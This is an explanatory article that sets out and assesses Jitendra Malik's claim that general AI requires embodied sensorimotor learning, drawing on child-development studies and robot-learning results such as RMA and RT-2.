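# Jitendra Malik's argument that general intelligence requires embodied sensorimotor learning

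## What does Malik claim?

Jitendra Malik is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who holds that intelligence rests on perceiving and acting in the physical world. In his view, language came later and builds on these abilities, both in human evolution and in each child's life. He concludes that an AI system that learns only from text lacks something that broad intelligence needs. Malik has made this case since 2020 in interviews, lectures and one short essay, as systems that learn mainly from text became the best-known form of AI.

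Malik took his doctorate at Stanford in 1985 and joined the Berkeley faculty in January 1986. For most of his career he worked on computer vision, which tries to get computers to interpret images. In 2014 his group published R-CNN, a method for finding objects in photographs. It trains a neural network on a large, general collection of labelled pictures, then adapts the network to finding objects. From about 2018 the group turned increasingly to robots that walk, find their way around and handle objects. The notice for his 2024 University of Washington lecture, *Robot Learning, with inspiration from child development*, lists a part-time post at FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, alongside his Berkeley chair. A February 2026 notice for a Carnegie Mellon seminar with the same title lists him as a vice president and distinguished scientist at Amazon, as well as a Berkeley professor.

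### The terms

In sensorimotor learning, an agent learns by sensing, moving, and sensing the result of its movement. One of Malik's examples is a child who turns an object over in her hands and sees it from new angles, each produced by a movement she commanded. The embodiment hypothesis is the larger claim that intelligence arises from this kind of interaction between an agent and its environment.

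Grounding is the connection between words or internal symbols and the things in the world they refer to. A child who hears "ball" while holding one has a grounded word. Much of the dispute is about whether a system can ground a word that it has encountered only alongside other words.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that first learns to predict text and often then trains on images, human feedback and particular tasks. Stanford researchers coined the broader term "foundation model" in 2021 for a large model that learns from broad data and that developers then adapt to many tasks. An LLM is one kind of foundation model, but others learn from images or protein sequences. Malik also draws his own distinction between "narrow" AI, which is competent in limited settings, and "wide" AI, which is competent across the range of human abilities.

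### What he has said since 2020

Malik gave the fullest spoken version of the argument's first half in a 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Fridman mentioned the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that language may be at the core of cognition, and asked whether vision or language was more fundamental. Malik thought the answer was very clear: "It is vision, which is the parent." He said one could see this in either phylogeny, the history of the species, or ontogeny, the development of the individual. In his account of evolution, animals that could move and see came first. Much later came primates that walked upright, then free hands, tools and bigger brains, with language sometime after that.

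Malik's next step matters most for the later dispute. He said that our ancestors of three or four million years ago already had "spatial intelligence". They knew that the world consists of objects, that these objects are related to each other, and that some events cause others. All human languages, he said, have constructs that depend on a notion of space and time, which "had to come from perception and action".

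"Vision" here is shorthand for perception coupled with action. Earlier in the interview, Malik had said that perception brings an animal no benefit without action. He also said that a learner should act and not only watch, because acting helps it tell causes from correlations. A medical trial does this by giving a treatment to some patients and withholding it from others, and a child does it on a small scale all day. Malik did not insist on a physical body for this. He wanted AI researchers to use both real robots and simulated environments, and he saw no fundamental obstacle to making the simulations realistic enough.

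Malik was less firm about what AI researchers should do than about the order of vision and language. He conceded that engineers sometimes succeed by ignoring nature's methods, since airplanes do not flap their wings, but he called learning like a child the approach he "would bet on". He did not yet apply the argument to language models.

In August 2021 a large group of Stanford researchers published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report of more than 200 pages. They also held a workshop on it, which opened on 23 August according to the agenda from the university's new centre for the subject (Stanford CRFM, 2021). Malik spoke there as a critic. Marcus and Davis, two other critics of the report, quote his best-known words on the subject in their commentary *Has AI found a new Foundation?* He announced a "strongly critical role, when we talk about them as the foundation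 of AI", and went on: "These models are castles in the air. They have no foundations whatsoever."

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis cited Malik as an ally, but they reach his conclusion for different reasons. They list seven things a foundation for AI would need, including a running model of the world, knowledge the system can reuse, and a basic framework of time, space and causality. The list includes neither a body nor learning by acting. One can therefore share Malik's doubts about language models without accepting his explanation of what they lack.

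In October Malik put his own case in writing. Malik's *Response on "Foundation Models"* runs to three paragraphs and begins with praise. He calls LLMs very useful for translation and speech recognition, and says he likes the idea of training big generic models and then fine-tuning them, which R-CNN had helped to pioneer. His quarrel is with what the word "foundation" suggests, namely that these models could be a template for all of AI research, as logic and expert systems were for earlier generations. Against that he sets the embodiment hypothesis, in the words of Linda Smith and Michael Gasser, two researchers who drew lessons for AI from how babies learn: "intelligence emerges in the interaction of an agent with an environment". He then names the components that he thinks AI needs:

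- perception, interaction and acting in a physical world
- models of commonsense physics
- theories of mind, meaning an understanding of what other agents believe and want
- language grounded in that world

The essay ends with an argument about research strategy that does not depend on the embodiment hypothesis being true. After forty years in the field, Malik thinks researchers concentrate too much on the current paradigm and notice too late when a big idea emerges in a neglected area. He thinks it makes sense for large technology companies to invest in language models, but wants universities to pursue a wider range of approaches.

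Malik gave a named faculty lecture at Berkeley on 20 March 2023, after ChatGPT had brought language models to general attention. According to the published description, Berkeley Talks' *Jitendra Malik on the sensorimotor road to artificial intelligence* (2023), he opened with natural intelligence because he thought artificial intelligence could not be discussed without it. He again started from the first moving animals, now dated to about 550 million years ago, and took a slogan from the perception psychologist James Gibson: "We see in order to move and we move in order to see." He also described a robot on stairs that trains its own vision using proprioception, the sense of its joint positions. According to Buteau's second-hand account in *Lessons from Jitendra Malik*, he contrasted AI's success on language-heavy exams with a list of ordinary kitchen tasks that a young person can do and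 a robot cannot.

That contrast is a version of Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 observation that it is easier to give a computer an adult's test performance than a one-year-old's perception and mobility. *Grounding Language Models in the Physical World* (Pansari, 2023), a listener's notes on Malik's August 2023 interview for the Robot Brains podcast, begins with the paradox. According to the notes, Malik argued that if evolution were compressed into a day, language would fill only the last two or three minutes, so it is implausible that all of intelligence resides in language. Children who start learning from books after the age of five already have a basic understanding of people and objects to build on. He proposed letting robots learn about the physical world first, then teaching them the basics of language on top of that and letting them pick up the rest in context.

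In 2021 Malik cited childhood as evidence of what text-trained models were missing, but he now uses it mainly as a source of methods for robots. He still spoke of the "sensorimotor road" in a May 2024 seminar, announced in MAVI's *Building AI from the Ground Up* (2024). The abstracts of his October 2024 University of Washington lecture and his 2026 Carnegie Mellon seminar contain no criticism of language models. Both start from the problem that robotics lacks data on the scale available to language and vision researchers. In the 2026 abstract, Malik argues that robotics can get around this by studying how children acquire motor skills.

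### The argument in steps

Malik has not published the argument as a numbered list. Put in order, his statements come to this:

1. Perception and action came before language in evolution.
2. They come before language in the development of each child.
3. Language takes its notions of space, time and cause from perception and action.
4. A learner that has only text lacks this base.
5. So a text-only learner cannot be the foundation of wide AI.

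The first three steps appear in the 2020 interview, where Malik spelled out the evolutionary order but discussed childhood mostly through examples. In one, a teenager can learn to drive in a short course because sixteen-year-olds are already "visual geniuses" and only need to learn how to control the car and how traffic behaves. Steps 4 and 5 date from 2021.

The argument is weakest between its third and fourth steps. Even if people got their notions of space and time from moving around and looking, a learner with only text might still recover those notions from the billions of pages people have written using them, such as directions, recipes, accident reports and physics textbooks. To conclude that a text-only learner lacks these notions, Malik needs a further premise, that text does not carry enough information to recover them. In the essay he states that LLMs lack sensorimotor grounding,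 but he does not argue that text could never make up for it.

Malik's argument is also ambiguous about what a text-only learner is supposed to lack. It might lack skill. A system that has only handled text cannot load a dishwasher, so if wide AI covers the whole range of human abilities, the system falls short of it almost by definition. Or it might lack understanding, so that even when it writes sensibly about dishwashers, its words are not connected to the things they describe. Malik's list of components covers both, since it includes acting in the world and grounded language as separate items. The claim about skill is easy to defend but has little bearing on language models as thinkers or writers. The claim about understanding is the controversial one, and whether a system can do kitchen chores does not directly settle it.

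### How strong is the claim?

On a strong reading, Malik claims that learning from text alone cannot produce general intelligence, however much text and computing power is used. The phrase "no foundations whatsoever" suggests this reading, and the claim appears as step 5 above. A single text-only system with general intelligence would refute the claim.

Malik's October 2021 claim is weaker. He names the components and says that neglecting "many of them" is "unlikely" to lead to successful approaches to wide AI, which allows that a programme might omit one or two and still succeed. Because this is a judgement of probability, one surprising success would not refute it, though a long run of them would make it hard to maintain. He does not believe that AI has to "slavishly mimic" the development of babies. He repeats the castles in the air metaphor, but now calls them "quite useful castles".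 He also says that LLMs had shown their power only in narrow settings "as of yet", which leaves room for change.

Malik's spoken and written claims do differ, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. Even at the workshop, he tied his criticism to the idea that these models are the foundation of AI, a qualification people omit when they repeat only the line about castles. In Pansari's summary of the 2023 interview, what we can learn from language alone "may be inherently limited", which falls well short of proving impossibility. A second listener, jisuhan, in *[Takeaways] Robot Brains Podcast S3 E20*, noted that the view on grounding language models could be proven incorrect, though those notes mix the guest's opinions with the listener's own. The strong reading thus rests largely on two sentences from one workshop. The 2021 essay is a better guide to what Malik is committed to, because he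 wrote it for publication and had time to choose his words.

### Stanford's reply

Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang answered the report's critics in Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), partly by explaining the name "foundation models". They chose "foundation" over "foundational" because "foundational" implies that the models supply fundamental principles. They use "foundation" to mean something that is built first and is unfinished by itself. They "neither claim nor believe" that such models alone are the foundation of AI, and call them one component of an AI system.

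The Stanford group confirmed that they had not meant that LLMs are a template for all of AI research, the claim Malik had attacked most directly. He had allowed in his essay that they might not have meant anything so strong. But their explanation keeps the idea that the foundation comes first, and Malik disputes the order of building. He would begin with perception and action and build language on top of them.

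In the other part of their answer, on grounding, Bommasani and Liang quote Malik's list of components with approval. They write that foundation models can be grounded and increasingly should be. They also point out that the category is wider than LLMs and give three examples. CLIP learns from pairs of images and texts on the internet, MERLOT learns from YouTube videos with transcribed speech, and PIGLeT joins a language model to a neural model of physical dynamics. Their point about the category is fair, and Malik has little reason to resist it, since a large model that learned from the experience of many robots would also be a foundation model, and he had already said that he likes the general recipe.

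The examples only partly answer the embodiment hypothesis. CLIP and MERLOT connect words with pictures, so they do not depend on text alone, but both learn from recordings that other people made. Neither moves objects and observes the result, which Malik said on the Lex Fridman Podcast is how children gain causal knowledge. PIGLeT comes closer because its second half models how physical situations change. If images and video are enough for grounding, Stanford's answer succeeds and the embodiment hypothesis is too strict, but if a learner has to act, more video would not supply what Malik says is missing.

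## Why would perception and action have to come before language?

In his 2023 lecture, summarised by Berkeley Talks, Malik said that the first multicellular animals able to move had an evolutionary advantage because they could look for food in different places. An animal needs vision or some other form of perception to know where to go. This is the reasoning behind the slogan he took from Gibson about seeing and moving.

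On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Malik said that the hominid line split from the other apes within about the last seven million years, and that the first primates to walk upright appeared perhaps five million years ago. He said that we do not know exactly when language arose, but argued that it "probably" came after the hands were free and the brain was much bigger. His evidence for a late date is that no other primate has language.

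Animals saw and moved long before anyone spoke, so step 1 of the argument has the order right. Step 3, that language took its notions of space, time and cause from perception and action, is harder to establish because fossils do not preserve concepts. Discover's *A Brain That Talks* describes a related theory from the neuroscientist Martin Sereno, that language evolved by building on vision. The article calls his evidence largely circumstantial because it comes chiefly from how the brain evolved.

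### The 24-hour clock

Malik compares evolution to a single day in which language appears in the last two or three minutes. Whether that timing is right depends on how many years the day covers and when language began. Pansari, whose notes report the comparison, writes that the day stands for "human evolution" but doesn't say how many years that is. Estimates of the age of language vary widely. Shigeru Miyagawa and colleagues argued in 2025, from genetic evidence about when human populations separated, that humans had the capacity for language by 135,000 years ago. Dan Dediu and Stephen Levinson argued in 2013 that Neanderthals had language too, which would make it about 500,000 years old.

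| What the day covers | Language 135,000 years old | Language 500,000 years old |
|---|---|---|
| Moving animals, 550 million years | 21 seconds | 79 seconds |
| The hominid line, 7 million years | 28 minutes | 1 hour 43 minutes |

Malik's day probably covers the whole history of moving animals. If it covered only the hominid line, two or three minutes would make language 10,000 to 15,000 years old, which is far too young. On the longer scale, two or three minutes would make language roughly 760,000 to 1.1 million years old, which overstates its age.

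The clock is good evidence that much intelligence does not need language. Pansari's notes make this point with other species, many of which behave in sophisticated ways without language in the usual sense. But how long an ability has existed does not measure how much it contributes. Writing is about 5,000 years old and would fill less than one second of the same day, yet science and law as we know them depend on it. Malik's 2021 essay relies on research about children and does not use the evolutionary argument.

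### Six lessons from babies

The essay quotes *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (2005), in which the psychologist Smith and the computer scientist Gasser set out six lessons. In 2020, Malik described the lessons as common wisdom among child development researchers, but not among AI researchers.

"Be multimodal" advises learning from several senses at once. Adele Diamond hid toys under boxes that were open on one side and found that nine-month-olds did better with opaque boxes than with transparent ones. When the infants could see the toy, they reached straight for it and hit the clear wall. Smith and two colleagues gave eight-month-olds either transparent or opaque buckets to play with at home. A month later, the infants who had played with opaque buckets still failed with Diamond's transparent boxes, while the others quickly found the openings because they had learned by touch what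 a solid, transparent surface looks like.

The lesson "be incremental" concerns the order of experience. In a task designed by Jean Piaget, an experimenter repeatedly hides a toy at place A, then hides it at place B while the infant watches. Infants of eight to ten months still reach for A. Individual infants stop making this error at about the time they start to move around by themselves. Researchers put infants who could not yet crawl into wheeled walkers, which got them moving three to four months early, and these infants began to search correctly sooner. This is stronger evidence that movement affects search than the match in timing, because the experimenters changed how the infants moved.

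"Be physical" means using the body and the surroundings to reduce what the mind has to work out. In one experiment, a toddler plays with two unfamiliar objects, one on the left and one on the right. The experimenter then removes both, directs the child's attention to one side of the empty table and says "dax". Children consistently take the word to name the object that had been on that side. The location links the word to the object, so they don't need to work out what the speaker intended.

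Smith and Gasser illustrate what exploration adds with four babies whom researchers followed weekly as they learned to reach for a toy. Some flailed and had to calm their arms, while others sat placidly and had to start lifting theirs. All of them learned similar reaching movements by trying things at random and repeating what made contact with the toy. In another experiment, researchers tied a ribbon from a three-month-old's ankle to a mobile overhead. Within minutes the infant discovered the connection and kicked more.

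Parents teach babies through social interaction. They imitate their babies' sounds, and when they name an object they look at it and wave it. One parent drew out the word "pull" while pulling out a toy tape measure, so that the sound lasted as long as the movement.

The sixth lesson is to learn a language, and Smith and Gasser give language a larger role than Malik usually does in his talks. Children learn their first words slowly, but between about 18 and 20 months most begin to add four to nine words a day. Smith and Gasser attribute the change to what children learn from their early words. A child who has learned "ball" and "cup" notices that solid objects with the same name usually have the same shape, and can then extend a new name correctly after one example. When researchers taught children this pattern directly, their vocabularies grew faster. Language also gives children knowledge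 of things they cannot experience, though Smith and Gasser think such knowledge may be less rich. They think language may even be what makes planning, logic and mathematics possible.

These studies support the general picture in step 2, but Smith and Gasser cite the bucket study as an unpublished manuscript and the work on words and locations as still in preparation. Perception starts developing some months before language, but the two then develop together. Children understand their first word at around ten months, when many are still making Piaget's error. This fits the sentence Malik quotes in his essay, in which the baby starts in a world that is "physical, social, and linguistic".

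### The ball and the driving lesson

Malik's favourite illustration of learning from several senses is a child playing with a ball. The child gets sparse information about the ball's three-dimensional shape from touch and an image of it from sight. These signals are completely different, but they come from the same object at the same moment, so each can correct the other. Malik calls this "self-supervisory". Most computer vision systems of the time learned from images that people had labelled, but the child can learn this way without labels or even knowing the word "ball". A child can learn in the same way from a glass bowl falling off a table, because the sight of the pieces and the sound of the smash arrive together.

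The ball example shows that a learner can find out about objects without language, but not that the learner has to act. Someone who only watches and listens can connect the breaking bowl with its sound. Action matters more when the child turns the ball over, because then she decides what she will see next. Malik says the child has "arranged" the learning data.

Malik used driver education to illustrate how prior knowledge speeds up learning. Unlike a neural network that starts as a blank slate, a teenager already knows that the world is three-dimensional, that near objects hide far ones, and roughly how people and things move. Malik thinks children have most of this knowledge by the age of two. A new driver can therefore cope with a skateboarder, or with junk falling from the back of a truck, even if the course covered neither.

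This is a good explanation of why people need so few lessons. Malik said that computer vision systems needed far more data than people do, but that enough data could in principle solve the skateboarder problem, so he did not rule out that a machine could drive without a childhood. He was pessimistic about fully autonomous driving in the near future. Self-driving cars have since come into commercial use without anything like sixteen years of growing up. Because these cars see and move, they are not a counterexample to the embodiment hypothesis, but they show that a machine can acquire a skill without learning things in the order people do.

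### Moravec's paradox

Moravec offered an evolutionary explanation of his paradox in the 1988 book *Mind Children*. He thought the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode a billion years of experience. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought". In his view, people find it hard because they have not had time to get good at it, not because it is especially difficult in itself.

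Malik's related explanation depends less on dates. People underestimate how much work seeing takes because they do most of it unconsciously, while they can feel the effort of playing chess or proving a theorem. Unlike Moravec, he did not assume that a recent ability would be easy to build, and in the same 2020 interview he predicted that language would be "the hardest nut to crack".

The most direct criticism of the paradox comes from the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). A proper test would take a broad sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for computers, and compare the ratings. Narayanan says nobody has done this. Many tasks are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or measuring the brightness of an image, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers seldom discuss either kind.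 They focus on tasks that people can do but machines cannot yet do, which are good research problems, and tasks where machines outdo people, which are useful. Looking only at these tasks makes it seem that what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa.

Narayanan also points out that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning transformed object recognition in 2012 and 2013. Malik's R-CNN followed a year later. The breakthrough was fairly sudden, even though evolution took hundreds of millions of years to refine vision.

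A weaker version of the paradox survives this criticism. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, claims only that a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly correlated with its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. A few such cases are enough to show that difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for AI, even if the two are not inversely related.

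The evolutionary explanation is harder to test. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), a study of which American jobs AI might automate, tries to make it measurable. It uses how much people vary in a skill as a proxy for how long evolution has had to improve it, on the assumption that people differ little in the oldest skills. But it also counts the amount of available data as a separate factor, and that might explain much of the pattern without evolution, since there are vast amounts of text to learn from and much less data about how to move a hand.

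The paradox only partly supports Malik's argument. Moravec held that human reasoning works only because older sensorimotor knowledge supports it, which is close to step 3. But he also held that a computer can reason well without that knowledge, which suggests that reasoning doesn't always depend on it. Narayanan is closer to Malik than Moravec is on this point, speculating that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a system can learn without what animal brains learned earlier. Someone who doubts the paradox can therefore still accept that reasoning depends on perception and action, and Malik would do better to rest his case on that dependence than on the paradox.

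### Does "first" mean "required"?

The fact that perception and action develop before language doesn't show that intelligence requires them. Digestion also came before language in evolution and comes before it in every child, yet nobody concludes that a thinking machine must digest food. To establish a requirement, Malik needs evidence that a learner deprived of action fails to learn.

In the classic experiment of this kind, published in 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark. For three hours a day, they put each pair in the light on opposite ends of a rotating arm. One kitten could walk, and its steps turned the arm. The other rode in a small carriage, so it saw much the same things but did not control its own movement. According to *Rediscovering Richard Held* (2020), the researchers then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a shallow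 drop under one side and a deep one under the other. The active kittens avoided the deep side, while the passive ones showed no sign of telling the two apart. *What Does Dorsal Cortex Contribute to Perception?* (2020) adds that the passive kittens also placed their paws abnormally when guided by sight.

Held and Hein concluded that an animal's own movements are crucial to developing visual skill. Their design supports this well, because the two kittens saw nearly the same things but only one controlled what they saw. However, the skill tested was using vision to guide the body, which the passive kittens had never practised, and they recovered after about two days of moving freely in the light. The experiment shows that watching is a poor substitute for moving when an animal is learning a kind of movement, but it did not test whether the same is true of learning words or reasoning.

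People born blind provide evidence against this view. Smith and Gasser themselves report that blind children develop spatial concepts comparable to those of sighted children, citing research by Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman. Landau and Gleitman also studied how a blind girl used words for seeing. When told to "look up", she raised her hands, while blindfolded sighted children tilted their faces. She had given the word a sensible meaning from her own experience. *Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults*, by Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019), found that blind and sighted people largely agreed about the shapes and textures of animals but agreed much less about their colours.

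This is a problem for Malik's remark that vision is the parent of language, if taken literally, but less of a problem for the embodiment hypothesis. Blind children touch, hear and move, and Smith and Gasser argue that the senses overlap so much that a child can learn about space with one of them missing. The blind participants' knowledge differed most on colour, one of the few properties that only vision supplies. Even so, some of what they knew about animals they had never touched must have come from what other people told them, or from inferences based on it.

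Children with severe motor impairments provide a more direct test of the role of action. Children with type II spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles from infancy, never walk unaided, yet their intelligence is generally normal. *Toddling into Language* (Jechil Sieratzki and Bencie Woll, 2002) reported that their language development was precocious. If crawling and walking were necessary for language, these children should have fallen behind.

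A defender of embodiment can answer that these children still act. They move their eyes, make sounds that bring a parent over, and handle objects to some extent. This is reasonable, but it weakens the hypothesis. If such limited movement is enough, then walking and skilled handling are helpful but not necessary, and the hypothesis is only that a learner needs some control over what it senses. Almost every child has some such control, so evidence from children can do little to confirm or refute this weaker version.

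A neural network can learn to match some words with images without having a body or choosing what to look at. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded Language Acquisition through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child*, trained such a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match video frames with the words that people were saying at the time. Given a word and four images from the child's world, it picked the right image 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, which was trained on about 400 million image-text pairs, scored 66.7 per cent on the same test.

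This is strong evidence that a passive learner can connect some words with things. But the test covered only 22 categories, most of them common objects, and the network did worse with unfamiliar pictures of objects on plain backgrounds. Malik's remark about who arranges the data also gives defenders of embodiment a good reply. Although the network did not act, the child turned his head towards what interested him and picked things up, and the adults around him often named what he was attending to. The system that learns from the data therefore need not be the one who acted, though useful data may still have to come from someone who acts in the world.

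Taking an active part does not always help a child learn. *Word learning from a tablet app* (2020) compared 30-month-olds in Germany and Malaysia who learned words in an active or a passive version of the same app. The passive group chose the right object more often, and in the Malaysian experiment they also looked longer at the objects as they heard the names. Tapping a screen is very different from handling a ball, and these toddlers had already spent two and a half years handling things, so the study is weak evidence about where a child's first concepts come from. It does suggest that action can hinder learning when it distracts the child, though it helps when it directs attention to the right thing.

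*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that a system could be intelligent without any intuition about the physical world, and that it could in theory acquire such intuition without a body. But it grants that a body makes this intuition significantly easier to learn, which is close to the hedged position in Malik's essay. The remaining disagreement is about physical intuition, which the paper treats as optional for intelligence and Malik counts among the things wide AI needs.

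## What have robots shown about the argument?

Almost every child learns to move before learning to talk, so studies of children can hardly show what would happen if the order changed. Engineers can choose the order for a robot. Malik's group builds on sensorimotor skills, starting with walking. Many other roboticists start with a model that has already learned from text and images on the internet, then train it to move an arm.

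### Walking without sight

The best-known result from Malik's side is Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), a method that enabled a 12 kg four-legged robot to walk over unfamiliar ground without a camera (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, *RMA*, 2021). Malik was one of the paper's four authors.

The right way to step depends on conditions that a robot can't measure directly, such as how slippery the ground is. In a simulator the programmers set these conditions, so they know them exactly. RMA puts them in a list, e, of 17 numbers covering the load and where it sits, the strength of each of the 12 motors, friction and the height of the ground. A neural network called the encoder, μ, compresses the list to eight numbers:

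z = μ(e)

Another network, the policy π, then picks the next action a from the robot's current state x, its previous action and z:

aₜ = π(xₜ, aₜ₋₁, zₜ)

The state consists of the joint angles and speeds, the tilt of the body and which feet are touching the ground. The action is a target angle for each of the 12 joints. Both networks train together by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The score rises when the robot moves forward, up to 0.35 metres per second, and falls for wasted effort, jerky movement and hard landings. When these penalties were at full strength from the start, the simulated robot learned to stand still, so the researchers began with small penalties and raised them gradually. Training took about a day on a desktop computer and covered 1.2 billion simulated steps.

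On a real robot nobody can supply e, so a third network, the adaptation module, estimates z from the last half-second of states and actions. It can do this because a joint's actual movement differs a little from the commanded movement, and the difference depends on the load, the ground and the other hidden conditions. The module also trains in simulation, where the researchers can compare each estimate with the true z. During this training the simulated robot walks using the module's own estimates, including the poor early ones, so the module learns from stumbles as well as from good walking. On the real robot the policy runs 100 times a second, using the latest estimate from the adaptation module, which runs 10 times a second.

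RMA trained a controller in a simulator and ran it on a physical robot, a process called sim-to-real, with no further training. The robot never failed on sand, mud or tall grass. It succeeded in 80 per cent of trials on a pile of pebbles and 70 per cent going down steps on a hiking trail, though it had not trained on stairs. It also crossed an oily plastic sheet, with plastic wrapped around its feet, in 90 per cent of runs. Kumar and colleagues ran only five trials of each indoor test, so their simulated comparison, which used thousands of runs, is firmer evidence that adaptation helps. The simulated robot succeeded 73.5 per cent of the time with the adaptation module and 52.1 per cent without it. A version that received the true z did only slightly better, at 76.2 per cent.

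These results fit Malik's account of skill quite well. The robot detects a slippery floor by moving on it and adjusts within a fraction of a second, without using language. When the researchers had a network estimate the actual physical quantities instead of z, success fell to 56.5 per cent. The useful information was about how to move, and it is hard to see how a written description could supply it so quickly.

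The comparison with a child is looser. Once the robot leaves the simulator, its estimate of z keeps changing but its networks do not, so it adapts without learning anything lasting. The robot also did all its practising in a simulator that people wrote using their knowledge of physics, so RMA depends on human knowledge as well as on the robot's own experience. This does not contradict Malik, who had accepted simulated practice in 2020.

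### Learning to see by walking

A robot without a camera detects a step by hitting it. In *Learning Visual Locomotion with Cross-Modal Supervision* (2022), Loquercio, Kumar and Malik added a camera to the same type of robot and used its legs to train its vision. At first, the robot walked without using the camera to guide its steps. The camera recorded a stair ahead, and when a foot landed on that stair moments later, the robot could calculate the stair's height from its joint angles. Using that measurement as the correct answer for the earlier picture, a network learned to predict from the picture what the legs would soon sense, with no person labelling any images. According to Berkeley Talks' summary of his 2023 lecture, Malik said the prediction looks 1.5 seconds ahead. The paper gives a distance instead, 15 centimetres in front of the robot.

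The blind controller climbed four test staircases about half the time. With 26 minutes of walking data, the robot climbed each of the four in all five trials. It also climbed 80 per cent of new staircases. When the researchers turned the camera about 30 degrees to one side, the robot began to stumble, but it recovered after about 80 seconds of further experience.

One comparison in the paper bears directly on whether a learner needs to act. The researchers trained one version only on data collected by the blind controller, and another on data that each improved version collected in turn. With about the same amount of data, the second did better. The blind robot tapped and tripped as it climbed, which spoiled some of its measurements, while a robot that could already see a little stepped more cleanly and collected better training data for the next round. This resembles Malik's remark that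 a child arranges her own learning data.

The authors write that Gibson's slogan about seeing and moving is false if taken literally, since blind people walk. They claim to have confirmed only its spirit.

Loquercio and colleagues trained their robot's vision in the real world because they thought it impractical to render realistic images fast enough for reinforcement learning. Such rendering has since become more practical. *GaussGym* (2025) trained a camera-based stair policy for the same model of robot entirely in simulation, then ran it on the real robot without further training, as a proof of concept. So a robot does not need physical experience to learn to use vision for walking, although the simulated robot still learned by moving and seeing the result.

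### Hands, humanoids and what comes next

Malik's group has added skills on top of walking. Malik's *Learning to Walk* describes a robot that finds its way around using cameras. The researchers added its navigation layer without retraining the walking policy. By 2024 the group had moved on to humanoids, and to robot hands that turn objects and twist caps off bottles. In the abstract of his Washington lecture, Malik called the combination of vision, touch and proprioception "key" to this kind of handling.

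A newer humanoid project relies more on watching. *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (Allshire, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which Malik co-authored, starts from everyday videos of people. Software reconstructs each person's movements and surroundings in three dimensions, then uses them to train a controller in simulation. A single policy lets a real humanoid climb and descend stairs, and sit on and stand up from chairs and benches. The robot needs practice to turn what the video shows into balance and force, but it learns what to do from recordings of people. Malik's recent work thus gives passive data a larger role than the example of a child experimenting with a ball suggests.

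None of these robots has learned a language or shown general reasoning, and the researchers did not set out to achieve either. The experiments support the claim that sensing and acting are a good way to learn physical skill. They do not test whether language depends on sensorimotor learning. Testing that would require training a robot in the order Malik proposed in 2023.

Deepak Pathak, another author of RMA, argues in TheWrap's *This Professor Has a Path Toward Human-Level AI. It Isn’t LLMs* that a language model trained on every physics textbook still could not visualise a ball falling from someone's hand. RMA is not evidence for this claim, because its networks turn joint readings into joint commands and nobody has shown that they can visualise a falling ball.

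### From language models to robot arms

The downward route became prominent in July 2023 with Google's RT-2, the first system its makers called a vision-language-action model (VLA). In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) started with models that had learned to answer questions about pictures, largely from about a billion image-text pairs from the web. They then trained these models to control a robot arm by treating movement as another kind of text.

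Each command is eight whole numbers. One indicates whether the task is finished, three give the change in the gripper's position, three give its rotation and the last sets how far it opens. The model receives a camera image and an instruction, produces the eight numbers, and receives a new image after the arm moves. The robot data came from 13 robots that people steered by remote control in office kitchens over 17 months. The data included more than 130,000 demonstrations, according to Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. During this training the researchers kept mixing in the original web data so that the model would retain what it had learned from it.

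To measure what the web data added, Brohan and colleagues compared RT-2 with two other systems that used the same robot data. One was RT-1, a much smaller Google model trained without a pretrained vision-language model. The other was a controller built on VC-1, a vision model designed for robotics.

| Success rate, per cent | Familiar tasks | New objects, backgrounds or places | New kinds of instruction |
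|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2, largest version | 91 | 62 | 60 |
| RT-1 | 92 | 32 | 17 |
| VC-1 | 63 | 10 | 11 |

The web training made no difference on familiar tasks, but it roughly doubled success in new settings and more than tripled it on instructions such as moving a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, who did not appear in the robot data. VC-1, which was pretrained on images without language, did worst, which counts against the idea that vision is the better starting point. But RT-2 was also a far larger model, so the table does not separate the effects of language and size.

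Web training made the robot better at choosing what to do, but Brohan and colleagues say it gave the robot no new motions. The robot did badly at picking things up by the handle, wiping with a towel and folding. When the researchers tested a version of the system on pushing unfamiliar objects, the robot went to the right pen but let it roll off the table. If web training had improved these skills too, the order of learning would matter much less than Malik thinks. RT-2 showed that a robot can learn about objects and words first and movements later, but it still had to learn the movements from robot data.

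### General models catch up with specialists

Later VLAs are better, though not simply because they are larger. In July 2026 FabriVLA, from the Chinese company Youibot, reached 90.0 per cent on a set of 50 simulated tasks such as pushing objects and opening doors. It has 0.89 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. π0, a well-known VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, has 3.5 billion and scored 47.9 per cent. 智东西's *国产VLA用0.89B参数登顶榜单，优艾智合正在打破工业具身“不可能三角* (2026), which reported the result, warns that there is still a gap between a high score in a standard setting and steady work on a production line.

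VLA researchers also disagree about how much the language part contributes. 机器之心's *反击VLA中「L」无用论* ("Countering the view that the 'L' in VLA is useless", 2026) puts the gain from using language properly at 20 to 40 per cent when models follow instructions they have not seen before. This is the same kind of benefit RT-2 had, and it is little evidence about whether language helps with grip or balance.

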